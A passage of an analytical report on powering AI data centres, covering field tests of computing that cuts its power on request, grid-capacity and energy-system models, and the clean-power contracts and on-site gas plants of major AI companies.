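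## Field tests of computing that adjusts to available power

The off-grid simulations treat the computers as a fixed load, so any hour with less than full power counts as a failure. But computers can slow down, pause or send work to another site, which would let a developer build fewer panels and batteries. Since 2025, engineers have run small clusters of AI chips this way, cutting their power by 10–40% for up to ten hours at a time.

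Operators can lower a cluster's power use without moving work elsewhere. They can cap the power of each chip, which reduces its clock speed, or give a job fewer chips. They can also save a job's state, pause it, and resume it later from the same point.

### The Phoenix test

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a field test on 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The cluster draws about 200 kW at full power. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, a startup that sells the control software, and the others work for Nvidia, a local utility and EPRI.

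Two utilities required the cluster to cut its power use to 25% below its average and hold it there for three hours during their peak hours on May 1 and May 3, 2025, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp up. Afterwards, it had to stay below its earlier level so that catching up on delayed work would not create a new peak. The cluster met these requirements on both days.

The jobs were a mix of training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference. Each was labeled with the average slowdown its user would accept over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The researchers ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed. In one experiment, which replayed a California grid emergency from August 2020, the cluster cut its power by 15% and then by another 10%.

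The researchers chose the labels themselves with advice from industry partners, so the test can't show how many paying customers would accept a 50% slowdown. They also measured in advance how each job's speed changed with its power. Jobs that allowed no slowdown, such as live services, ran without power cuts, so the rest of the cluster had to make the whole reduction. In one mix of jobs, these took up 14 of the 32 servers. If all servers drew equal power, a 25% cut for the whole cluster would have required a 44% cut on the other 18.

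### Faster cuts, longer cuts and moved work

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial in London on a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent the cluster 22 requests to change its power use, some without warning, and the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. One request copied the surge in demand when television viewers switch on their kettles during a football match. Another copied the sudden loss of power plants after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. Others asked for cuts of 10–40% lasting two to ten hours.

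The cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets in these requests, and high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed. However, all the jobs were training, fine-tuning or batch inference, in which users aren't waiting for the answers. According to TD World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026), a National Grid executive concluded that data centres can connect "without major new network capacity", but a 130 kW trial is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

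In one London run, the cluster followed the grid's carbon intensity, updated every five minutes, and used more power when the electricity was cleaner. Of all the trials, this run came closest to following the sun and wind. It was an easier test than running off-grid, because a national grid's carbon intensity varies far less than the output of one solar plant.

Williams and colleagues also tested inference, using simulated user requests from a benchmarking program, on two Oracle clusters of 80 H100 chips each in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. They capped each Ashburn chip at 375 watts for three hours, and a router sent about a tenth of the requests to Chicago. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds. The transfer depended on Chicago having spare chips, which the software switched on as requests arrived.

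### Commercial scale

Aurora, a 96 MW data centre in Virginia, is the first large site designed around this software. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) described it as the software's first commercial rollout. Fortune reported in March 2026 that it would open later that year, once a series of pilots had succeeded, and NVIDIA describes large-scale commercial deployment as the "next step". Aurora would be almost 500 times the size of the Phoenix cluster. Williams and colleagues note that at such sizes the software also has to coordinate the cooling and the building's power equipment.

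Investors are funding this approach before the results are in. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reports that Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion. Google says it has more than 1 GW of demand it can reduce when grids are short of power, according to TechRadar's *Google, Nvidia, and Emerald AI launch Alliance to advance data centers*. That is commercial scale, but the figure describes capacity and is not a measured result for AI jobs.

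### Sending requests to wind farms

Grid operators ask for cuts in power use during a few peak hours, but a wind farm's output varies all the time. In *XWIND*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose putting small data centres at wind farms and sending language-model requests to whichever sites have power. They calculated how much computing this could support and separately tested the routing software on real chips.

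The researchers started with 890 GW of large wind farms, running or under construction, within a 50-millisecond network round trip of Microsoft's data centres. Each site would get only as many chips as its wind farm could power in about 80% of hours. They estimate that these sites could host more than 10 million H100s, about half as much computing as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

Using a year of European wind data, researchers found that a group of wind-powered computing sites would have at least 70% of its full power 87–89% of the time and less for the other 960 to 1,140 hours a year. Installing fewer chips, so that each wind farm could power them in 90% of hours, raised the 87–89% figure to more than 97%. The researchers would fill the gaps with batteries, solar panels or grid power.

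The hardware test divided 64 A100 chips into three groups that stood in for three wind-powered sites. The groups' power limits followed a two-hour record from three American wind farms, scaled down to fit. The largest site lost half its power during those two hours. Requests arrived at random times, with lengths drawn from Microsoft's records of real use. Every three minutes, each site set how many servers to run and at what clock speed. The router then sent each site requests in proportion to its number of servers multiplied by their clock speed, and reduced the share of any site that was answering slowly.

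With routing in fixed proportions, the slowest 1% of coding requests took at least 546 seconds, compared with at least 7.9 seconds with the full system. Under heavier load, the slowest 1% of chat requests still took at least 31 seconds. The method that only left some servers idle did far worse, at 539 seconds, partly because an idle server draws about 30% of its peak power. The researchers assumed perfect wind forecasts and ignored network delays, and they tested only two hours of wind, so the results don't show how the system would perform in a calm week.

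### How much room existing grids have

Power companies build enough plants for the hour of highest demand, so much of their equipment stands idle the rest of the time. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much new load American grids could take if the new users cut back in the busiest hours. The researchers, at Duke University, used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the country's peak. In each area, they took the highest demand seen in summer and in winter as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load and cut it whenever the total went over that limit:

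cut in one hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal limit (or zero, if this is negative)

share cut = total of the year's cuts ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

For each area they searched for the new load that gave a chosen share, averaged over the nine years.

| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load (GW) | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
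| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Colangelo and colleagues write that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 GW. The Duke figures support the 25% only as an average. If the new load gives up 0.5% of the energy it could use in a year, it loses the equivalent of 44 hours at full power, spread over 177 hours, which is an average cut of 25%. But the cut is deeper than 25% in about 70 of those hours and deeper than half in about 20. A site that could do only what the Phoenix cluster did would need batteries or generators to cover the deeper cuts. The Duke researchers count the use of that backup power as a cut too, since it reduces what the site takes from the grid.

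The estimate leaves out transmission lines, so a new data centre could overload local lines even when the region has power to spare. It also leaves out how quickly power plants can change their output. But most grids keep reserves above their past peaks, which would leave more room than the researchers assumed. They call the result a first-order estimate and warn that as solar and wind grow, shortages are moving away from the hours of highest demand, so a limit based on past peaks could miss a shortage on a calm evening with moderate demand.

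The 98 GW is room for more users at peak hours, not new energy. A load that size would use about 850 TWh a year, more than four times what all American data centres used in 2024. Since solar and wind plants already run almost whenever they can, most of that energy would come from burning more gas and coal until developers built new plants.

In return, users get an earlier connection, since a utility that can count on the cuts may be able to postpone new lines and plants. Starting a year earlier gains 200 times as much computing as 0.5% cuts lose in a year. Utilities have started to offer such terms. Norris and colleagues cite a pilot by the California utility PG&E, and Williams and colleagues report that some grid operators revised their rules after a FERC order in December 2025.

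### Three hours or five days

An off-grid site can't draw on idle gas plants, and its worst shortages last much longer than a grid's peak. In the earlier example, a 1 GW site with 6 GW of panels falls 45 GWh short over five cloudy days. The table shows how much of that gap the site could close by cutting its computing.

| Cut | Energy saved | Share of the 45 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for 3 hours, once, as in Phoenix | 0.75 GWh | 2% |
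| 25% for 3 hours on each of the five days | 3.75 GWh | 8% |
| 40% for 10 hours a day, the deepest and longest London cuts combined | 20 GWh | 44% |
| 25% day and night | 30 GWh | 67% |
| 37.5% day and night | 45 GWh | 100% |

Whether to cut computing or buy equipment depends on how often shortages occur. At a rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour, the three-hour cut loses up to $1.8 million of computing. Five of the 60 MW, 240 MWh battery blocks that Newkirk and colleagues use in their designs would cover the same shortage. At the study's prices, they would cost about $320 million, or $39 million a year over 13 years at a 7% discount rate. Batteries are therefore cheaper if such cuts are needed more than about 20 times a year. The Duke figures for a 0.5% share imply about 80 cuts a year.

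Slowing the computers by 37.5% for five days would lose at most $108 million. Batteries or extra solar panels could also close the gap. The 45 GWh of batteries would cost about $1.5 billion a year on the same terms, and the 3.6 GW of panels would cost about $310 million a year over 25 years. Slowing the computers is cheaper than either unless such spells come about three or more times a year. The field tests have covered short cuts in power use, which batteries can often handle more cheaply, but not the long ones in which flexible computing would save the most.

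These losses are upper limits if idle servers draw no power, because capping a chip's power usually reduces its speed by a smaller percentage, and operators can delay their least valuable work first. If idle servers still draw 30% of their peak power, the site has to idle 54% of its servers to save 37.5% of its power. Over five days, the operator could avoid this by switching the idle servers off, since restarting them takes only minutes.

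Owners are less willing to cut their computers' power use when the work is more valuable. Norris and colleagues mention a Bitcoin mining company in Texas that at times cut its load by 95%, and in one month earned more from these cuts than from mining. AI chips earn far more per kilowatt-hour than mining hardware, so few AI companies would cut their load that much for grid payments alone.

### Training runs and live services

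A training run can absorb a long shortage fairly well. Running 37.5% slower for five days would delay a three-month run by about two days. The difficulty is that the operator has to slow or pause all the run's chips together. The largest training job in Phoenix used 64 chips, and none of the trials slowed a run across thousands. Pre-training jobs (the first and longest stage of training) also lost more speed under moderate power caps than fine-tuning or inference did. Norris and colleagues warn that a quick drop in a large load can upset the voltage on weak parts of the grid.

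Live services can't be delayed, though their demand falls at night. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) reports that developers commonly build a data centre for either training or inference. Many sites would therefore lack the mixture of jobs that made the Phoenix cuts possible. If inference uses 80% of AI servers' power by 2030, as Smith and colleagues expect, pausing every training job would cut the total by only 20%. Some inference can be delayed, such as summarising a large archive overnight, but nobody has measured how much.

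Moving live requests to another site avoids the wait, but that site needs spare chips and power. This helps solar sites little at night, because darkness reaches the whole continental United States within a few hours. It works better for wind sites. Reddy and colleagues cite data in which the combined output of four wind sites in different European countries varied 36% less, relative to its average, than the output of one.

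## Energy-system models of who gets the new power

Sending AI work to wind farms adds less power than it seems to if other customers already use the farms' output, because those customers would have to get their electricity elsewhere, often from a coal or gas plant. Governments also want new solar and wind farms to replace existing fossil-fuel plants. Researchers use models of whole energy systems to estimate how much new output would be left for AI.

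### Who else wants the electricity

The IEA forecasts that world electricity use will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to about 30,700 TWh in 2027 (reported by Electrek, 2026). The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes the growth to industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres. In 2025, electricity use grew 38% for electric vehicles and 17% for data centres, but pv magazine notes that both made up only a small part of the total increase.

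China accounts for almost half of the growth that the IEA expects to 2030, or roughly 2,700 TWh. Huang and colleagues cite an IEA projection that Chinese data centres would use about 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, or about 6% of China's growth. Data centres account for around half of US growth.

Renewable output should rise by about 1,000 TWh a year and world demand by about 1,100 TWh, so new renewables would leave little to replace existing plants. The IEA expects gas and nuclear power to fill the gap and coal generation to fall only slightly. On these figures, if a data centre uses a terawatt-hour of new solar output, someone else has to use a terawatt-hour of gas or coal power, unless the data centre's demand leads developers to build more solar than they otherwise would have.

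### How a model divides the supply

A whole-system model is a large cost calculation. The modeller enters existing plants and power lines, the cost of new ones, and each region's demand in every hour of a sample year. A program then searches for the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = yearly cost of new plants, lines and batteries + fuel and running costs

The plan has to balance supply and demand in every region and hour:

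generation + battery output + imports = demand + battery charging + exports

Solar output in an hour can't exceed the installed capacity multiplied by that hour's capacity factor. No transmission line can carry more than its rating, and new plants have to fit on suitable land. Many models also cap how much capacity builders can add by a given year.

The program finds the cheapest way to supply everyone, without assigning particular solar farms to particular users, so a new user's effect depends on which limits the system has already reached. Suppose a region uses a constant 10 GW, of which solar and wind supply 3 GW on average and gas plants supply 7 GW. A 1 GW data centre then opens. If solar is the cheapest source and builders can add more, the program adds solar. If builders have already reached the cap, gas plants supply the whole extra gigawatt.

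Statistics on electricity sources usually don't show this difference because they assign every user the region's average mix. In the capped case, the data centre would appear to run on 27% solar and wind (3 ÷ 11), although all the extra electricity came from gas. The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* uses local grid mixes and on-site generation, so contracts with distant wind and solar farms don't change its figures.

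### Expected sources by region

The 2024 figures below come from that analysis, and the 2030 world mix comes from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*. The 2030 regional figures come from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, as reported in Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* and UA.News' *Data center emissions to rise by 70% by 2030*.

| Region | Data centres' electricity, 2024 | Expected for 2030 |
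|---|---|---|
| United States | gas over 40%, renewables 24%, nuclear about 20%, coal about 15% | gas about 60% |
| China | coal nearly 70%, renewables nearly 20%, nuclear nearly 10% | coal about half (AI data centres), mostly renewables for the rest |
| European Union | – | renewables about 70%, then nuclear and gas |
| World | coal 30%, renewables 27%, gas 26%, nuclear 15% | renewables over a third, gas about 30%, coal about 20%, nuclear over 10% |

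The IEA now seems to expect a larger gas share for American data centres than it did in 2025. That year it projected that gas would supply them with over 130 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, and renewables with 110 TWh more. Those figures imply a gas share of about half, compared with 60% in the new projection. Part of the difference may come from what the 60% covers. Mint applies it to AI data centres and UA.News to all data centres, and both relied on a Guardian article.

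As of August 2026, developers planned about 180 GW of new American gas plants linked to data centres, nearly the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union. Many of these plants will not be running by 2030. The IEA analysed satellite images covering 50 GW of planned on-site plants and found that, in February 2026, developers had not started work on three-quarters of that capacity. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030. Much of the remaining gas power would have to come through the grid, partly from existing plants running for more hours.

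### Why the fastest-growing sources supply a minority

Solar and wind started from a small base, so they can lead the growth in electricity supply for years and still provide a modest share of the total. The IEA expects their share of world generation to rise from 17% now to 27% in 2030. A data centre on the world's average mix that year would get about a quarter of its electricity from them.

Data centres will probably get a smaller share of their electricity from renewables than the average user. Renewables, including hydropower, will supply 37% of the world's electricity by 2027, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, but only a little over a third of data centres' electricity in 2030. Location is probably the main reason. The United States and China account for about 70% of data-centre electricity use, and many of their sites are in regions that depend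 on gas or coal. Most Chinese data centres are in the east, while much of the country's solar and wind power comes from the north and west.

In 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for renewable energy to power all data centres by 2030. Michael Thomas, founder of the market research firm Cleanview, told Axios that this would require decarbonising most of the world's grids in less than five years (*UN's renewable-powered AI goal meets physical reality*).

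### Moving the computers to the power

Developers can also build data centres where electricity, land and water are easier to get, and send the work there over fibre-optic cables. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, modelled this for 2030. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and modelled the power supply of 149 countries, dividing 24 major markets into regions and treating every other country as a single point. Their program places new data centres to minimise

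yearly construction and operating costs + penalty × capacity left without a connection

Each new site can draw power from the grid or from its own plants. Power lines can carry their present capacity plus planned additions. Where no plans exist, the researchers let lines grow to three times their present capacity by 2050, which allows about 40% more by 2030. Wind and solar farms cannot be built on forests, protected areas, steep land or, under the stricter assumptions, cropland. Cooling systems and on-site plants must stay within a local limit on water use. The researchers also exclude places where investors would be unlikely to recover their money.

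Distance is limited by how long users will wait. The researchers allow 100 milliseconds for a request to travel to the data centre and back, including 5 milliseconds of processing. Light in a fibre takes 0.010 milliseconds per kilometre for the round trip, and cables run about 20% longer than a straight line, so the farthest allowed site is

(100 − 5) ÷ (0.010 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

This is enough for computers on the Arabian Peninsula to serve London. Qu and colleagues assume that a quarter of AI work can run anywhere because nobody is waiting for the result, and that 5% of all computing, such as robot control, must stay close to its users.

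The study combined four IEA scenarios for data-centre growth with nine climate-policy scenarios, for 36 combinations. If countries relied on expanding local supply, 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Relocating data centres would connect more than 95% of that capacity, leaving less than 1% of the total waiting. Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity would otherwise have gone to the United States and Europe.

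When demand grows slowly, Canada receives 47% of the relocated capacity and Norway 18%. When it grows quickly, Canada's share falls to 29% because good sites become scarce, and much of Europe's relocated capacity goes to the Middle East. In the slow-growth case, construction costs for relocated sites, excluding servers, are $9.60 per watt of computing capacity, compared with $17.70 for sites that stay put and generate their own power.

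The favoured places are not always rich in solar and wind power. Canada, for example, is favoured for its hydropower, cold air and cheap land. Moving capacity from Europe to North Africa would raise emissions by 16.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In most regions, scenarios with more solar and wind leave more data centres waiting, because variable output needs more transmission and backup. Europe is an exception because in these scenarios nuclear power grows faster there than solar and wind.

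Qu and colleagues take each country's future mix of grid power plants from the climate scenarios, so their results can't show whether new data centres would lead developers to build more solar and wind farms for the grid. The model also leaves out fibre-cable capacity, data-protection rules and governments' wish to keep computing at home. If those rules blocked moves across borders, much of the benefit would disappear, because most of the relocated capacity moves to another country.

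### Electricity that nobody uses

Relocation could be especially useful where solar and wind output goes to waste. Grid operators in key markets curtailed nearly 200 TWh of wind and solar power in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, according to Trend's *IEA sees renewables reaching nearly 45% of global power generation by 2031* (2026). The IEA expects curtailment to exceed 800 TWh by 2031, nearly 8% of all wind and solar output. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, less than the total curtailed that year.

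Estimates of curtailment may not be comparable. Daily Sabah reports that China alone curtailed enough power in the first half of 2026 to supply Mexico for a year. That would be more than 300 TWh, which exceeds the IEA's total for all of 2025. Curtailment may have jumped, or the two figures may count different things.

The surplus tends to come in short bursts, such as sunny middays in spring. If it were all available during the same 1,500 hours of the year, using 200 TWh in that time would take 133 GW of data centres, more than the world's present 120 GW, and they would stand idle for the other 83% of the year. Even free electricity would not make this worthwhile, because the rent lost on idle chips would far exceed the savings on power.

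A 1 GW data centre that ran all year could use the surplus when it was available and buy other power the rest of the time. In this example, the surplus would cover 1.5 TWh of the 8.76 TWh it used each year, or 17%. That would lower its fuel use and bills, but on a calm night it would still need a full gigawatt from other sources.

Location also limits how much of the surplus data centres can use. Operators often curtail a solar farm because the lines leading out of its region are full, so a data centre can use the spare output only if it is on the same side of the bottleneck. Huang and colleagues describe this problem in China, where curtailment occurs in northern provinces far from the main users. Chinese policy gives priority to data centres in the west, which should help.

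Other buyers also want cheap surplus power. In some regions, solar and wind farms with batteries already deliver electricity for less than $75 per MWh, and those batteries can move midday output to the evening. New transmission lines would also carry some of the surplus elsewhere. A data centre built to use surplus power could therefore have much less of it available after a few years.

### Does AI demand add renewables or prolong fossil fuels?

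Some analysts expect AI companies to finance solar and wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built. The IEA raised its forecast of American solar growth partly because of data centres, which supports that view. Others expect AI to keep fossil plants running. According to Huang and colleagues, the Virginia utility Dominion Energy has said in planning documents that it might have to postpone closing some fossil plants and build more gas capacity. American coal use also rose in 2025, but the IEA attributes this to higher gas prices and fewer plant closures, which federal policy encouraged.

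*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) presents an economic model in which either outcome can occur. A policymaker first decides how much renewable power to make available to AI, and a developer then chooses how capable an AI model to build. Renewable power is cheaper, so the developer uses it first and buys fossil power, which is assumed to be unlimited, for the rest.

Capability, *x*, runs from 0 to 1, the best that current methods can achieve. The developer's profit is

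profit = θ × x^λ − cost of the energy used

energy used = k × x^(1+α)

Here θ is the market value of the most capable AI, and k is the energy it needs. The exponent λ sets how fast value rises with capability, and 1 + α sets how fast energy use rises. The outcome depends mainly on whether λ or 1 + α is larger.

For example, suppose the most capable AI needs 100 TWh a year, and renewable power costs $50 per MWh and fossil power $100. Suppose also that value rises with the square of energy use, up to $8 billion, when λ is larger, and with the square root, up to $16 billion, when 1 + α is larger.

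| Renewable power available (TWh) | λ larger: total use (TWh) | λ larger: fossil power (TWh) | 1 + α larger: total use (TWh) | 1 + α larger: fossil power (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 44 |
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 64 | 24 |
| 64 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When λ is larger than 1 + α, the developer builds nothing until 40 TWh of renewable power is available. The full-scale project then breaks even, so the developer builds it and buys 60 TWh of fossil power. The partial supply of renewables has therefore increased fossil use. When 1 + α is larger, the developer would use 64 TWh of fossil power even without renewables. Renewables replace that power first, and any further supply lets AI grow without fossil fuels.

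The policymaker weighs AI's economic benefits against climate damage and the rising cost of building renewables. Gui and Dai assume that AI reduces climate damage by helping people adapt, for example through better forecasts, so the policymaker wants more capable AI as the climate worsens. If λ is larger than 1 + α, the policymaker may fund only the renewables needed to make the full-scale project profitable and accept the remaining emissions, which Gui and Dai call the "adaptation trap". If 1 + α is larger, more capable AI depends on cheaper power, so the policymaker has a reason to fund more renewables.

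Gui and Dai then estimated the exponents from data for 2023–2025. Energy use rose with an exponent of 2.47. Value rose with an exponent of 3.46 in the United States, 3.19 in China and 1.98 in the European Union. Renewable contracts supply 0.6% of AI's electricity in the American case and about 72% in the Chinese case once AI reaches full scale. They supply all of it in the European case, but AI there reaches only 58.5% of its maximum capability.

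These results are uncertain because each region's value exponent comes from only three yearly observations, and other estimation methods can reverse the classifications of China and the EU. The 0.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's report that data-centre companies have signed renewable contracts equal to almost half of their industry's electricity use worldwide. Gui and Dai used the price of a stricter contract, which matches 80% of the buyer's electricity use hour by hour, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

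The more durable finding is that extra renewables can increase fossil use if they make a much larger AI project profitable. The variable output of solar and wind makes this more likely. The favourable result for Europe reverses if renewable power is available less than about 98% of the time, and solar and wind can't reach that level without storage or backup. Gui and Dai suggest cheaper connections and storage, a carbon price, or rules that require clean power to match use. A carbon price would make large fossil-powered projects less profitable, whereas cheaper renewables alone might not.

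### What the models assume about speed

Models can give opposite answers about solar because they make different assumptions about how quickly each source can expand.

| Study | Assumption about speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, fast AI growth | long queues delay grid connections | fossil fuels supply nearly half of data centres' added electricity to 2030 |
| Qu and colleagues | planned power lines are ready by 2030 | 10–15% of data-centre capacity still waits unless it moves |
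| Gui and Dai | renewables need time to build, fossil power is available at once | fossil power fills every gap |
| *Grid Capacity Expansion* | every new plant and line takes time to build | solar in the cheapest plan rises from 4.7 to 43.9 GW |

In the IEA's 2025 scenarios, data centres rely more on fossil fuels when AI grows faster. Renewables would supply about half of the additional electricity that data centres use by 2030 in the central case, and at least 55% if AI grew slowly. In the fast case, renewables would grow about 45% more than in the central case, but fossil fuels would supply most of the remaining increase. Coal generation for data centres would grow twice as fast as in the central case, and gas 1.5 times as fast.

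The assumption that fossil power can expand quickly is reasonable for existing plants that can run more hours, but much weaker for new gas plants, because turbine deliveries now stretch into 2031. The IEA doubts that on-site gas plants would be faster than waiting for the grid. Norris and colleagues estimate that American grids could take 98 GW of flexible load, which suggests that existing plants could cover several years of AI growth. Once those plants have no spare hours left, a model with realistic construction times for new gas and solar should favour solar more than Gui and Dai's does.

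Faster grid connections could also change the results. The IEA estimates that grid upgrades and connections that allow occasional cuts could make room for 1,200–1,600 GW of the advanced-stage projects now waiting in queues, including solar and wind farms, batteries and data centres. If grid operators connected the data centres much sooner than the solar and wind farms, fossil plants would supply more of the electricity in the meantime.

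## What AI companies have bought and built

Four technology companies sign about half of the world's corporate contracts for clean power, but the plants that AI developers have built for their largest sites mostly burn gas. A company can buy a solar farm's output and still power its data centre from another source.

### What a contract buys

A power purchase agreement often works as a price guarantee. Suppose a company with computers in Virginia guarantees a new Texas solar farm $40 per MWh for everything it produces over 15 years. The farm sells its power on the Texas market. When the market price is $25, the company pays the farm the missing $15, and when it is $60, the farm pays the company the extra $20. The company also receives certificates that let it claim the farm's output as its own, though its computers still draw power from the Virginia grid.

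Banks lend more readily to a plant with a fixed income, so a contract can get a new solar farm built. That helps with the first of the three tests, enough energy over a year, but it doesn't shorten the data centre's wait for a connection or supply it at night. A contract with an existing plant adds no energy. Meta, for instance, has a deal for 2.1 GW from existing nuclear plants, announced with its Prometheus campus in Ohio.

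New farms also take time to build. In February 2026 the French company TotalEnergies agreed to sell Google 1 GW of solar power from two Texas farms for 15 years, according to Power Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*. Industrial Info Resources expects the larger farm to be finished by the end of 2028. It also says most of Google's Texas projects are not particularly close to the farms, and only two are on the grid the farms feed.

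BloombergNEF counted 55.9 GW of corporate clean-power deals in 2025, 10% below the previous year's record. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed 49% of that, or about 27 GW. Meta and Amazon signed 20.4 GW, including 4.7 GW of nuclear power. The United States had a record 29.5 GW of deals, but the number of corporate buyers there fell by half to 33, Utility Dive reports. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) puts the solar contracts of the largest cloud companies at more than 40 GW in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with BloombergNEF's figure of about 27 GW for the four companies across all clean sources.

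By late February 2026 the four companies held contracts for about 135 GW of clean capacity, according to S&P Global. At capacity factors of 25–35%, this capacity would generate an average of 34–47 GW, compared with the 55 GW that all the world's data centres used in 2025. Some of the plants haven't been built yet. S&P Global also estimates that data centres bought about 180 TWh through such contracts in 2025, which on paper covered two-thirds of the roughly 270 TWh they used. Both figures are probably for the United States, because 270 TWh is only a third of the firm's estimate of worldwide data centre use.

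### Yearly or hourly matching

The share of a data centre's power that counts as solar depends on the period over which its owner compares generation with use. In the Las Vegas example, the panels generate more energy on a clear day than the site uses, so the site looks fully solar-powered in daily totals. Without a battery, though, the panels cover only 44% of its use hour by hour.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the most widely used rules for reporting corporate emissions, lets companies match clean power purchases to electricity use over a year. Under its "Scope 2" rules for purchased electricity, a company reports one emissions total based on the grids where it operates and another that subtracts its renewable contracts, according to Trellis. The Protocol has proposed letting companies subtract only clean power generated in the same hour they use electricity, on a grid that could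 deliver it to them. It says this would reduce the number of companies "reporting inputs that they could not have consumed".

Google and Microsoft support closer matching, while Meta and Amazon oppose it, according to Net Zero Compare. Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026) quotes a manager at the clothing company Patagonia who fears "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy". The organisation's consultation results, published in July 2026, showed that only 22% of commenters strongly favoured the hourly proposal.

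The dispute over hourly matching is mainly about incentives. Opponents expect companies to buy less clean power if they have to find it for every hour, and some argue that a solar farm on a distant coal-heavy grid can prevent more emissions than one near the buyer. Supporters reply that yearly matching rewards companies for buying more midday solar power in places where operators already switch solar farms off. Hourly matching is the more useful measure of whether solar and wind can run AI, because it shows the shortfall that other plants have to cover.

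It also directs money toward storage. For a project in Minnesota, Google is supporting 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and an iron-air battery that can deliver 300 MW for 100 hours. The battery's 30 GWh would equal two-thirds of the five-day cloudy-weather shortfall at the 1 GW solar site in the earlier example.

### Google's plants in Texas

Google has gone furthest in building solar and wind next to its data centres. In December 2024 it partnered with Intersect, a solar and battery developer. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then bought Intersect for $4.75 billion, closing the deal in March 2026. Their first shared site is in Haskell County, Texas, where 640 MW of solar panels and 1.3 GWh of batteries were due to start operating in June 2026. Intersect (2026) reported that month that construction of the data centre beside them had only recently begun.

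At the average capacity factor of American solar plants, the Haskell panels would produce about 150 MW on average. By Ember's ratio for Las Vegas, the batteries could supply a constant load of only about 75 MW through the night, so a large data centre there will need the Texas grid after dark. But the solar plant was ready before the building, so solar construction did not delay this project.

The second site, Meitner, is in the Texas Panhandle. Google and Intersect announced its construction in June 2026, with more than 1 GW of wind, solar and batteries. They promise that most of the site's power will be clean from the first day, with on-site gas generators supplying a minority share. Google has not disclosed the load or the opening date. If the whole gigawatt were wind and solar, it would average 240–340 MW at national capacity factors. If that supplied just over half of the site's power,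 the data centre would use less than 0.7 GW on average, which would still make it a large AI site and the first of its size to run mainly on wind and solar beside it.

Google is also using gas. It is deploying 930 MW of off-grid turbines at its campus in Armstrong County, also in the Panhandle, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros's 2026 SemiAnalysis article, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They describe Google as historically the most reluctant of the large technology companies to burn gas on site.

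### Gas turbines at Abilene

Crusoe is building an AI campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, a region with many wind farms. According to Crusoe (2026), the company energised the first two buildings, of 100 MW each, in under a year and expected to finish six more by the end of 2026, bringing the total to 1.2 GW. The campus draws power from the Texas grid and from an on-site gas plant of about 350 MW.

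Oracle has described the gas plant as backup for a site that draws mainly on the grid, according to WTOP's *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). But in September 2026 a Crusoe executive said the plant supplements a limited grid supply while the company waits for more grid power (Saxena, 2026, in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*). The paperwork supports the executive's account. In January 2025 Crusoe raised the expected running time of some turbines from 5,880 hours a year to 8,760, or every hour of the year, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by a firm that assesses infrastructure risk.

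Texas approved the plant's first permit in six days, and Crusoe finished the ten turbines about 17 months later, in January 2026. But according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the campus went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, and the third and fourth buildings, due in March 2026, were still not online in June. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a finished building without chips.

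Amazon built a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, that runs on grid power. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, it passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much. The site with an early grid connection therefore reached that size before the one with its own turbines, although a developer starting today may not find a similar connection.

OpenAI declined to expand at Abilene in March 2026, and Microsoft took the space. Crusoe is adding a 900 MW on-site power plant for two new buildings there and expects the first building to have power in mid-2027.

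### Project Jupiter

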